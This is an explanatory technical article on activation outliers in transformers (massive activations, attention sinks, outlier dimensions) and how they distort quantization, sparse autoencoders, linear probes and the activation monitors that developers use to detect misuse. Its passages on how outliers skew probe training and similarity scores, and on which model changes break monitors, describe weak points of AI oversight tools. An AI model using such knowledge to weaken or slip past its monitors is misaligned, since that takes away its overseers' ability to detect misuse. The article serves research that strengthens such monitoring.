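# Activation outliers in transformers: what quantization research implies for probes, sparse autoencoders and activation monitors

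## Why do quantization and activation monitoring run into the same problem?

Activation outliers are numbers inside a transformer, the neural network behind nearly all current language models, that are tens to thousands of times larger than the numbers around them. Some appear in the same place for almost every word the model processes, while others appear at only a few positions in a text. They cause problems in two fields, quantization and interpretability. Quantization means rounding a model's numbers to a small set of values so that they can be stored or computed with fewer bits and the model needs less memory. Interpretability is the study of what information those numbers hold. It has produced tools such as the activation monitor, which checks a model's internal state for signs of misuse while the model is running.

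Quantization researchers have spent years cataloguing outliers and designing methods to handle them. Those methods might also help with interpretability, depending on how outliers cause problems in each field. Explaining those problems requires some background on what a transformer computes.

### What a transformer computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream, and interpretability researchers still use the paper's terms. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's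 starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. It has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The values in those coordinates are activations.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer assigns a weight to each token in the text so far, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the original token's residual stream. The feed-forward layer (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

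Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. An outlier that an early layer writes can therefore persist through the middle layers, where people usually attach monitors.

Before each layer, most current models also normalize the vector. The common method is RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies by a learned constant gᵢ, the gain:

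RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

The older LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean before rescaling it. Zhang and Sennrich dropped that step in RMSNorm and got comparable results with 7 to 64% less running time. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which doubles when every coordinate doubles, so the output does not depend on the vector's overall size.

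The root mean square of a vector depends heavily on any single coordinate that is much larger than the rest. A vector of 4,096 coordinates, each of size about 1, has a root mean square of about 1. Raising one coordinate to 1,000 increases the root mean square to about 15.7, so every other value reaches the next layer roughly sixteen times smaller, before the gains apply. The model normalizes only the copy of the stream that each layer takes in, so this normalization doesn't limit the values in the stream itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that a second normalization, applied to what each block adds to the stream, suppresses the most extreme values.

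### Rounding to eight bits

Models commonly use 16 bits for each number. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis et al., 2022) reduced this to 8 bits for nearly all the arithmetic in the attention and feed-forward layers. In models with at least 6.7 billion parameters, these layers hold 95% of the parameters and account for 65 to 85% of the computation. The change cut memory use by about half, enough to run a 175-billion-parameter model on a single server with consumer graphics cards.

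The most common way to round is symmetric, or "absmax", quantization. It maps the numbers onto the whole numbers from −127 to 127:

step = max|xᵢ| / 127, qᵢ = round(xᵢ / step)

The computer stores the small integers qᵢ and the step, then multiplies each integer by the step to recover an approximate value. The largest value in the set determines the step for all of them.

If all values lie between −1 and 1, the step is 1/127, or about 0.008, and rounding barely changes them. Adding a single value of 60 raises the step to 60/127, or about 0.47.

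| Original value | After rounding, largest value 1 | After rounding, largest value 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.94 |
| 0.62 | 0.622 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.047 | 0 |
| −0.18 | −0.181 | 0 |
| −0.91 | −0.913 | −0.94 |

Any value with a magnitude below half a step, about 0.24, rounds to zero. If the ordinary values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, that is about 57% of them. The rest round to ±0.47 or ±0.94. The format still has 255 levels, but nearly all of them cover the empty range of magnitudes between 1 and 60.

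Dettmers and colleagues measured this damage in real models using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. With one step size for each whole matrix, 8-bit rounding raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, which is worse than a model a tenth of its size under the same rounding. Giving each token its own step size helped only a little, because almost every token in these models has outliers that make its step size too large.

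### Probes, dictionaries and monitors

The simplest tool for reading a model's activations is a linear probe. To build one that recognizes, say, requests for help with hacking, a researcher collects texts with known labels, runs them through the model, and records the activation vector x at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits a weight for each coordinate and one constant, so that

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

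comes out high for hacking requests and low for everything else. A standard function (the sigmoid) turns the score into a probability, and a threshold turns the probability into an alarm. The language model itself does not change.

A probe finds only what its builder had labels for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to list what is in the activations without deciding beforehand. Reading off single neurons does not achieve this: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction, with the directions overlapping. An SAE is a small second network that learns a large set of such directions, the dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector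 from a few of them. In the notation of Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc), x̂ = W_decᵀ z + b

Each entry of z measures how strongly one dictionary direction, or feature, is present. The function σ keeps most entries at zero. One version uses ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, and adds a penalty on the sum of the rest during training. TopK keeps only the k largest positive entries, and JumpReLU uses a separate learned threshold for each feature. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, focused their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 features, and listed monitoring a network for a particular feature among the uses they had in mind.

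An activation monitor is a probe or similar classifier that runs while people are using the model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) contrasts it with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al.) estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. An activation monitor adds almost nothing by comparison, because it only has to classify activations that the main model has already computed.

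Several developers have adopted activation monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind runs misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and that its best probes performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Anthropic's CC++ classifier uses a linear probe. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a monitor with about 350,000 parameters for the company's model Beam. It scores every token, and running it on an extra graphics card slowed the system's output by only 0.6%.

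Activation probes have been weaker on accuracy. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They proposed using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a check that needs more compute. Kramár and colleagues found that such a chain made fewer errors than either part alone, while using the language model for only 8% of cases. The newest activation monitors compare better with text monitors. The Reflection AI monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages in its test set, while a text monitor caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

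These systems take different inputs. McKenzie and colleagues used the residual stream before normalization, including its outliers. Alfano and colleagues first apply RMSNorm, which rescales the vector to a standard length. Rescaling alone does not remove an outlier, because it divides every coordinate by the same number. The largest coordinate stays just as dominant unless the learned gains shrink it.

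### The common cause

The rounding step is one of several quantities that a single large coordinate can take over. Interpretability relies on three others.

SAE training minimizes squared error, the sum of (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over all coordinates. If an SAE reconstructs a value of 60 with a 1% error, the remaining 0.6 adds 0.36 to the sum, as much as missing a value of 0.6 entirely. Reducing the outlier's remaining error therefore lowers the sum more than capturing most of the ordinary coordinates does. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs can score almost perfectly on this measure while missing much of the rest of the activation.

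Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. It is also a sum over coordinates:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two vectors of 4,096 coordinates with unrelated values of typical size 0.3 have a cosine similarity close to zero. Setting the same coordinate to 60 in both vectors raises it to about 0.91, even though the other coordinates are unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that between one and five coordinates dominate cosine similarity in the later layers of models such as BERT and GPT-2.

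Probes meet the problem during training. Gradient descent, the usual procedure, changes each weight a little at a time in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by that weight's input:

change in wᵢ = −η (p − y) xᵢ

Here p is the predicted probability, y is the true label (0 or 1), and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A weight on a coordinate of 60 moves 200 times as far as a weight on a coordinate of 0.3. The score multiplies each weight by its coordinate, so the first weight's update changes the score 40,000 (200²) times as much as the second's. If the learning rate is small enough to keep the large coordinate stable, the weights on the other coordinates barely change.

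Course notes from Willamette University give the example of predicting a property of cars from their weight in pounds, which averages about 3,000. The large input forces the learning rate below 10⁻⁷. At that rate, the constant term would need about 10 million steps to move by 0.1. The notes recommend rescaling the input to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

How much this hurts a probe depends on how it is trained. Kramár and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues both used AdamW, an optimizer that evens out the step sizes between weights. That reduces the imbalance in the example from 40,000 to about 200, which is still large. Standardizing each coordinate removes the imbalance, which changes how easily training finds a linear separation between two classes. As *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out, standardizing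 does not change whether such a separation exists.

### Different aims

Quantization and activation monitoring share the same arithmetic but have different goals. A quantized model is good if its output matches the original model's. Nobody needs to understand the activations in between, but their outliers must be preserved because the model depends on them. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier coordinates to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

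Someone reading the activations wants to know what the text is about or what the model is about to do, and the outliers may reveal little about either. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates mostly tracked a token's position in the text and whether it was punctuation. They also found that these coordinates did not dominate the model's behaviour, which seems to contradict the result from Dettmers and colleagues. But Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate at a time from the last four layers of small models, where little computation remains to be disrupted, while Dettmers and colleagues removed the whole set from a far larger model. Size alone is a poor guide to how much a coordinate matters to the running of the model, and a coordinate can matter in that way without carrying much information about the text.

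A change to a model can also affect its output and a monitor to different degrees. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports that quantizing a model rarely breaks monitors trained on the original, while further training breaks them far more often. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast.

For the same reason, a remedy for one problem can be useless for the other. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Quantization researchers use such rotations to spread large values across many coordinates. A value of 60 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates adds or subtracts only about 0.94 in each, and the rounding step in the earlier example falls from 0.47 to less than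 0.02. But rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the two unrelated vectors still have a cosine similarity of 0.91, and the squared error of an SAE's reconstruction is unchanged.

Deleting the outlier coordinate brings the similarity score back to nearly zero. A monitor's builder can do this without changing the model's output, because the monitor works on a copy of the activations. The model itself still needs the value of 60, so anyone quantizing the model still has to represent it.

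## What kinds of outlier do transformers produce, and why?

A single coordinate stuck at 60 is a simplified example. Real transformers produce extreme values in several patterns, and a remedy for one can have no effect on another. The differences are easier to see if we treat one layer's residual stream as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate.

- An outlier dimension is a column with large values in many or most of its rows.
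- A massive activation is a single enormous cell, usually in the first token's row. A whole text may contain only two or four of them.
- A column with a large, nearly constant mean holds almost the same value in every row.
- An attention sink does not appear on the grid. It is a token that receives much of the attention from later tokens, whatever the text is about.

Papers often use one word for two of these patterns, or two words for the same one.

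### Outlier dimensions

The usual definition of an outlier dimension comes from Dettmers and colleagues, who counted a coordinate as an "outlier feature" if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. Their "feature" is a coordinate, not a direction in an SAE's dictionary. The thresholds are practical choices. They chose the magnitude threshold of 6 because 8-bit rounding stopped hurting the model once they handled every coordinate above that size separately. They set the other two thresholds so that a model with 125 million parameters would have just one outlier.

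They looked at the vectors that enter the attention and feed-forward matrices, most of which come straight from a normalization step. Ordinary coordinates in these vectors usually lie between −3.5 and 3.5. The table gives outlier counts for six models. The last column describes each model's most common outlier by its quartiles, which divide its values into four groups of equal size.

| Model | Parameters | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected | Quartiles |
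|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 1 | 25% | 6% | −8, −7, −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2 | 41% | 35% | −11, −9, −7 |
| Fairseq | 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% | −25, −16, −9 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 6 | 62% | 28% | −21, −17, −14 |
| Fairseq | 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% | −44, −40, −35 |
| Fairseq | 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% | −63, −58, −45 |

Even the largest of these models has only seven outlier dimensions out of about 5,000. Nearly all the outlier dimensions take only positive or only negative values.

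Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, when outliers spread to every layer and 8-bit rounding begins to fail. But the models on either side of that gap, GPT-J and a Fairseq model, came from different organizations and used different software, so size may not explain the whole jump. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same data against perplexity, they found that outliers spread smoothly as models improve. They concluded that size is only one of several causes, which include the amount and quality of training data.

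### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes much larger and rarer values in the residual stream itself. It loosely defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produced about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four were massive. The largest reached 2,622, while the median was 0.2. The largest value was 7,100 in Mixtral 8x7B and over 15,000 in Llama 2 70B. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that some values in Gemma 3 exceed the float16 limit of about 65,500 and turn into infinities.

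Massive activations occur at fixed coordinates, which in Llama 2 7B are always 1415 and 2533. The tokens where they occur vary more between models. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token, Llama 2 7B also at the first period or line break, and Mixtral at some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". In Llama 2 7B they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

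The size of massive activations barely depends on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and in the 13B model the figures were 1,278 and 15. When Sun and colleagues replaced the values with their averages, the 7B model's perplexity stayed at 5.47. Setting them to zero instead ruined the model's predictions. Sun and colleagues therefore compare massive activations to a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input.

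This pattern does not hold for every model. Owen and colleagues applied the same definition to 18 models and found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B. In Falcon 2 11B the largest value grows in several steps through the middle layers, and in Gemma 7B it peaks at the last layer. Anyone choosing a layer for a monitor would have to measure the specific model.

### Attention sinks

An attention layer contains many heads, which work in parallel. Each head computes a score for every token it can see and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

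weight on token j = exp(scoreⱼ) / (exp(score₁) + exp(score₂) + … + exp(score_n))

The weights are all positive and always add up to 1.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across attention sinks while trying to run models on endless text. To save memory, they limited attention to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Once the opening tokens dropped out, Llama 2 13B's perplexity reached 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the 1,020 most recent ones lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. In Llama 2 7B, nearly every head beyond the first two layers attends heavily to the first token.

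Later work counts a head as having a sink if one token receives more than 30% of its attention on average. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B have a strong sink at the first token by that standard. The first token is often a special beginning-of-sequence token, which many models place before every text. But sinks can occur elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the first period or line break attracts attention and also carries massive activations.

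Barbero and colleagues point to papers from 2019 that described the pattern before it had its current name, calling it "null attention" or a "no-op", an operation that does nothing.

### Coordinates with a large, nearly constant mean

Simon and colleagues study columns whose average is large compared with their variation from token to token. They summarize a whole layer with one ratio:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

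Here μ is the vector of the coordinates' means and σ is the vector of their standard deviations. They compute γ after normalizing each token's vector. γ is below 1 in GPT-2 and about 15 in AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. These columns are large at every token, but how much they dominate varies between layers of the same model. Such columns are more common in biological and image models than in language models. Sun and colleagues found one in MAE, an image model, where coordinate 927 is large at every position.

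A massive activation has a small mean and a large standard deviation, almost the opposite of a constant column. Suppose a coordinate equals 2,557 at one token out of 4,096 and stays near zero at the rest. Its mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is about 40. Subtracting the mean would remove almost all of a constant column but barely change this spike.

### Conflicting labels

Simon and colleagues contrast their columns with the "token-level" outliers of quantization research, which they describe as properties of individual inputs. They cite Sun and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues as examples. The description fits Sun and colleagues' massive activations, which appear at only a few tokens, but not the outliers in *LLM.int8()*, which Dettmers and colleagues say occur at almost all positions, though in only a few coordinates.

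Those outliers can come close to a constant column, as in the 13-billion-parameter model in the table. Its most common outlier affects 73% of positions and has a median of −58. Even if it were zero at all other positions, its mean would be around −40 and its standard deviation below 30. But an outlier dimension does not need a large mean. In a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters, the most common outlier has quartiles of −9, −6 and 9, so positive and negative values partly cancel. The *LLM.int8()* criterion counts how often a coordinate is large, whereas γ compares the means with the variation, and the same coordinate can satisfy both.

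Sources also disagree about who discovered massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces them to Dettmers and colleagues, but Sun and colleagues had tested for that connection. They applied a version of the *LLM.int8()* criterion to Llama 2 and found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which contained massive activations. This is good evidence for treating outlier dimensions and massive activations as separate phenomena, at least in Llama 2.

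Size alone does not distinguish the two kinds of outlier, because papers measure activations at different points in the model. In Llama 2 7B, normalization shrinks the value of 2,557 to about 55 before the learned gains apply. That is close in magnitude to the −58 in the table, although the 2,557 occurs at a single token and the −58 at most tokens.

### How a massive activation forms

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. It counts each attention layer and each feed-forward layer as a separate block, so Qwen3 8B has 72 blocks. In that model, block 14 creates the massive activations and blocks 70 and 72 remove them.

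The block that creates them is a feed-forward layer. In these models it has a gated design, with two matrices side by side where the simpler version has one:

output = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is the function x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to x for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones.

Suppose SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. Each entry in the brackets is then one weighted sum of h multiplied by another, so the output grows with the square of the input. For a given output coordinate k, a matrix Sₖ collects all the weights involved, and the output is about hᵀSₖh. In most coordinates many directions of h contribute. In the few coordinates that produce massive activations, a single direction s accounts for nearly everything:

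outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s·h)²

The constant λₖ is very large in these coordinates. Squaring s·h also makes the layer highly selective. Before the gains apply, normalization gives h a length of √d, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 coordinates. If h points in a random direction, (s·h)² is around 1. If h aligns moderately with s, at a cosine similarity of 0.5, (s·h)² is (64 × 0.5)², or 1,024, so the token produces an output about a thousand times larger than a typical token does.

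The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction s and differ mainly in λₖ, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. The four massive activations that Sun and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B fit this well. They are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the ratios 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7, as expected if each pair belongs to one token.

The first token's vector lines up with s because the token can attend only to itself. This reduces the attention layer to multiplication by a matrix that is the same for every prompt, and that matrix turns the vector towards s. The researchers tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models in first position, and at least 98% of those tokens produced massive activations. Periods and line breaks come to behave like a first token because normalization makes their vectors unusually large in the early layers, and many heads then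 make them attend mostly to themselves.

The residual stream carries the massive activation forward almost unchanged, because the values that the middle blocks add to these coordinates are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the activation by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign.

### From a spike to a sink

In between, normalization changes what the attention layers receive. The figures below use average values from Llama 2 7B and omit the gains.

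| Coordinate of the first token | In the residual stream | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1st massive activation | 2,557 | 55 |
| 2nd massive activation | −1,507 | −32 |
| Typical coordinate | 0.2 | 0.004 |

The normalized vector has two sizeable entries and thousands that are almost zero, so it keeps almost nothing from the token's other coordinates. Because the two large entries have the same ratio across tokens, every token with massive activations has almost the same normalized vector. In Llama 2 7B, such tokens differ before the spike forms but have cosine similarities close to 1 afterward.

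Each attention head then multiplies the normalized vectors by learned matrices to produce a query and a key for every token. The score that one token gives another is the first token's query multiplied by the second token's key:

score = q·k / √d_head

where d_head is the number of coordinates in the head. The key of a token with massive activations comes from just a few rows of the key matrix, so it is nearly identical in every text. In some heads the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. Those heads give the token a high score regardless of content, and it becomes a sink. In other heads the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, and no sink forms.

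A sink token contributes little specific information to the tokens that attend to it. Sun and colleagues isolated the sink tokens' contribution to an attention layer's output and found that it was nearly identical for every receiving token and very similar across texts.

Massive activations thus lead to sinks in these models, but neither requires the other. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested this by training a series of 7-billion-parameter models. In the baseline, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46% of heads had a sink. Adding a normalization step cut the largest activation to 520 but left sinks in 45% of heads. Computing the training loss only on tokens 1,024 to 4,096 of each sequence instead raised the largest activation to 38,470 and reduced the share of heads with sinks to 13%.

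The gated feed-forward layer is not essential either, since massive activations also developed in models with an ungated layer, a purely linear one, or no feed-forward layers at all. In the linear and attention-only models, they built up gradually and reached only 600 to 700. The quadratic mechanism therefore explains the sudden jump in current models better than it explains why large values arise at all.

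### One coordinate as the trigger

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) disputes one step of this account, the assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged at tokens with massive activations. The paper compares the vector before and after SiLU in six models. If the assumption held, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be close to 1. Llama 2 7B came reasonably close, with 0.97 and 0.81, but Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.23 and 0.16, and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ scored 0.30 and 0.12. The paper concludes that the assumption roughly holds for only one of the six models.

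Mao and colleagues' own explanation of massive activations begins with a single coordinate of the feed-forward layer's input, which is coordinate 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 there, and all its other coordinates were below 2 in size. The remaining tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in coordinate 894. To test whether this coordinate was the cause, they fed the layer random vectors and moved the largest entry into coordinate 894, and massive activations appeared. None appeared when they moved the same entry into coordinate 0 or 1742 instead.

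The output still grows quadratically. If the trigger coordinate has a large value x, each hidden unit j receives about x times its gate weight and x times its up weight. SiLU sets the unit to nearly zero if the first product is negative and lets it through if it is positive. The units that pass contribute an amount proportional to x²:

output ≈ x² · (α₁ω₁ + α₂ω₂ + … + α_mω_m)

Each ω is a column of W_down scaled to length 1, and each α is a fixed number that depends only on the weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, almost all of the weight falls on column 1417, which is itself concentrated in a few coordinates. In each of the other five models, two or three similar columns share the effect.

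The correction applies to the claim about the layer as a whole, which fails in most models. The measurement of SiLU covers all hidden units, including thousands that play no part in the spike. In the few units that produce the spike, the gate value is large and positive, and SiLU(x) is close to x in that range. The formula λₖ(s·h)² can therefore still be a fair description of the affected coordinates, with s pointing mostly along the trigger coordinate.

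Mao and colleagues also changed the trigger directly, replacing its usual value of about 8.8 at the first token of ten sentences with a range of others and measuring attention in the next block. With strongly negative values, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's share of attention fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. This confirms that massive activations strengthen the attention sink. But 0.46 is still a large share for one token, so something else must contribute.

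In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) help explain how the trigger becomes large enough. They examined Qwen3 4B, where the jump happens at layer 7, and found that the normalization just before that feed-forward layer enlarges the first token much more than the others, because the token's values are concentrated in coordinates with large gains. Most of the amplification then happens in the feed-forward layer. None of the three studies explains why training produces this arrangement.

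### Why training produces sinks

One explanation starts from the softmax function, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. Xiao and colleagues argue that the attention therefore has to go somewhere, even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it.

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) argues that some attention heads cause outliers by learning to leave the residual stream unchanged. In its account, these heads attend to tokens that contribute almost nothing, which requires weights near zero on all other tokens. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it. If a head attends over one sink and 1,000 ordinary tokens with equal scores, the sink's score must be 11.5 higher than the others to get 99% of the attention, and a larger share requires a larger gap. According to this argument,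 training keeps widening the gap, and the large scores require large activations elsewhere in the network.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that behaves this way. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. The vector the head copies from the beginning-of-sequence token is the shortest of those they compared, so attending to that token changes very little.

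The strongest support comes from giving models another way to switch a head off. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* includes a model in which a learned gate scales each head's output according to the current token's vector. The gate reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46% to 6% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, with the same perplexity. A gate that could not respond to the input left 41% of heads with sinks. The first gate therefore seems to work because it lets the model switch a head off in some contexts but not others.

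Attention repeatedly averages information across tokens, and with enough layers or a long enough text, this can make the tokens' vectors too similar to be useful. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it down. They bound how much a change in one token can affect another by multiplying the attention weights along each path between the two tokens, then adding up the results for all paths. If a sink takes 90% of the attention in every head, the weights on other tokens are about a tenth of what they would otherwise be, so the contribution of a three-step path between ordinary tokens falls by a factor of about 1,000.

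An experiment on Gemma 7B changed one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread. It spread much further without the beginning-of-sequence token. This shows that the trained model relies on its attention sink to limit mixing between tokens. It is weaker evidence about why the sink developed, because removing a token that the model normally receives could disrupt the model in other ways.

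The over-mixing account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report support for both predictions, but the results in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* fit the second poorly. Raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the share of heads with sinks only from 42% to 46%. Removing the early positions from the training loss reduced that share to between 1% and 13%. The paper concludes that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by discarding attention to distant ones.

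However, they measured sinks in sequences of 64 tokens, and the models with the low figures had never been trained to make predictions at such early positions. Part of the drop could come from testing those models under unfamiliar conditions. The comparison between 256 and 4,096 tokens does not have this problem, so it is stronger evidence against a simple link between text length and sinks.

These explanations overlap more than they conflict. A head that does nothing also mixes no information between words, and a head that does not attend to distant words mixes less. Researchers still disagree about which benefit drives the development of sinks during training.

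### Why the values line up with single coordinates

None of this explains why outliers occupy individual coordinates. Rotating the residual stream together with the matrices that read from and write to it leaves a transformer's behaviour unchanged, so coordinate 1415 should be no more special than any other direction. Researchers say a network has a privileged basis when its coordinates have a special role.

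Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of these outliers. They measured them using kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. They ruled out the normalization layers and the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the optimizer most developers use to train transformers.

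Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of the gradient, and that direction does not depend on how anyone draws the axes. Adam rescales each weight's step separately:

change in wᵢ = −η mᵢ / √vᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, mᵢ is a running average of that weight's gradient and vᵢ is a running average of the gradient's square. On the first step, mᵢ/√vᵢ is plus or minus 1. If two weights have a gradient of (4, 3), gradient descent moves them in the proportion 4 to 3, but Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If the axes were rotated so that the same gradient became (5, 0), Adam would move only the first weight, which is a different direction from its step in the original axes. Training with Adam therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

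Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested the idea in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* by training small language models with Adam and with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They found a privileged basis only in the models trained with Adam. This is direct evidence, but the models were much smaller than those with the most extreme outliers. The gains that Shi and colleagues identified also act on individual coordinates, so they may reinforce an alignment that Adam starts.

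Adam can explain why outliers align with the coordinate axes, but not why they are so large. In the Llama 2 7B example, two massive activations give the first token's vector a length of about 2,970 and nearly the same direction in every text. Rotating the axes would preserve both the length and this consistency in direction.

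## How do outliers distort similarity scores and linear probes?

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether a model treats two tokens alike. A large coordinate that both activations share raises the score, and it also hides how much the rest of the activations differ. Suppose two activation vectors share a coordinate with the value 300, and their remaining coordinates form two vectors of length 20 with a cosine similarity of c. The score for the whole vectors is

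cos(u, v) = (300² + 20²c) / (300² + 20²) = (90,000 + 400c) / 90,400

The cosine similarity is 0.996 when the remaining parts are at right angles, 0.991 when they point in opposite directions, and 1 when they are identical. The differences between the two tokens can therefore change the score by less than 0.01.

A constant outlier like this one compresses the range of scores, but a pair with a higher c still scores higher. An outlier that varies between tokens distorts the scores more, because they then depend mostly on which tokens have the outlier. If the coordinate is 300 at some tokens and 0 at others, two tokens that both have the outlier score about 0.996, while a token with it and a token without it score between −0.07 and 0.07.

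### How few coordinates decide the score

Timkey and van Schijndel measured both effects in four early transformers with 768 coordinates each. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate how much each one contributes:

contribution of coordinate i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the coordinates that contributed most, recalculated the similarities and computed r², the share of the variation in the original scores that the new scores explain. An r² near 1 means the removed coordinates had only shifted the scores, while an r² near 0 means they had determined which pairs looked similar.

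| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | r² after removing one coordinate | r² after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

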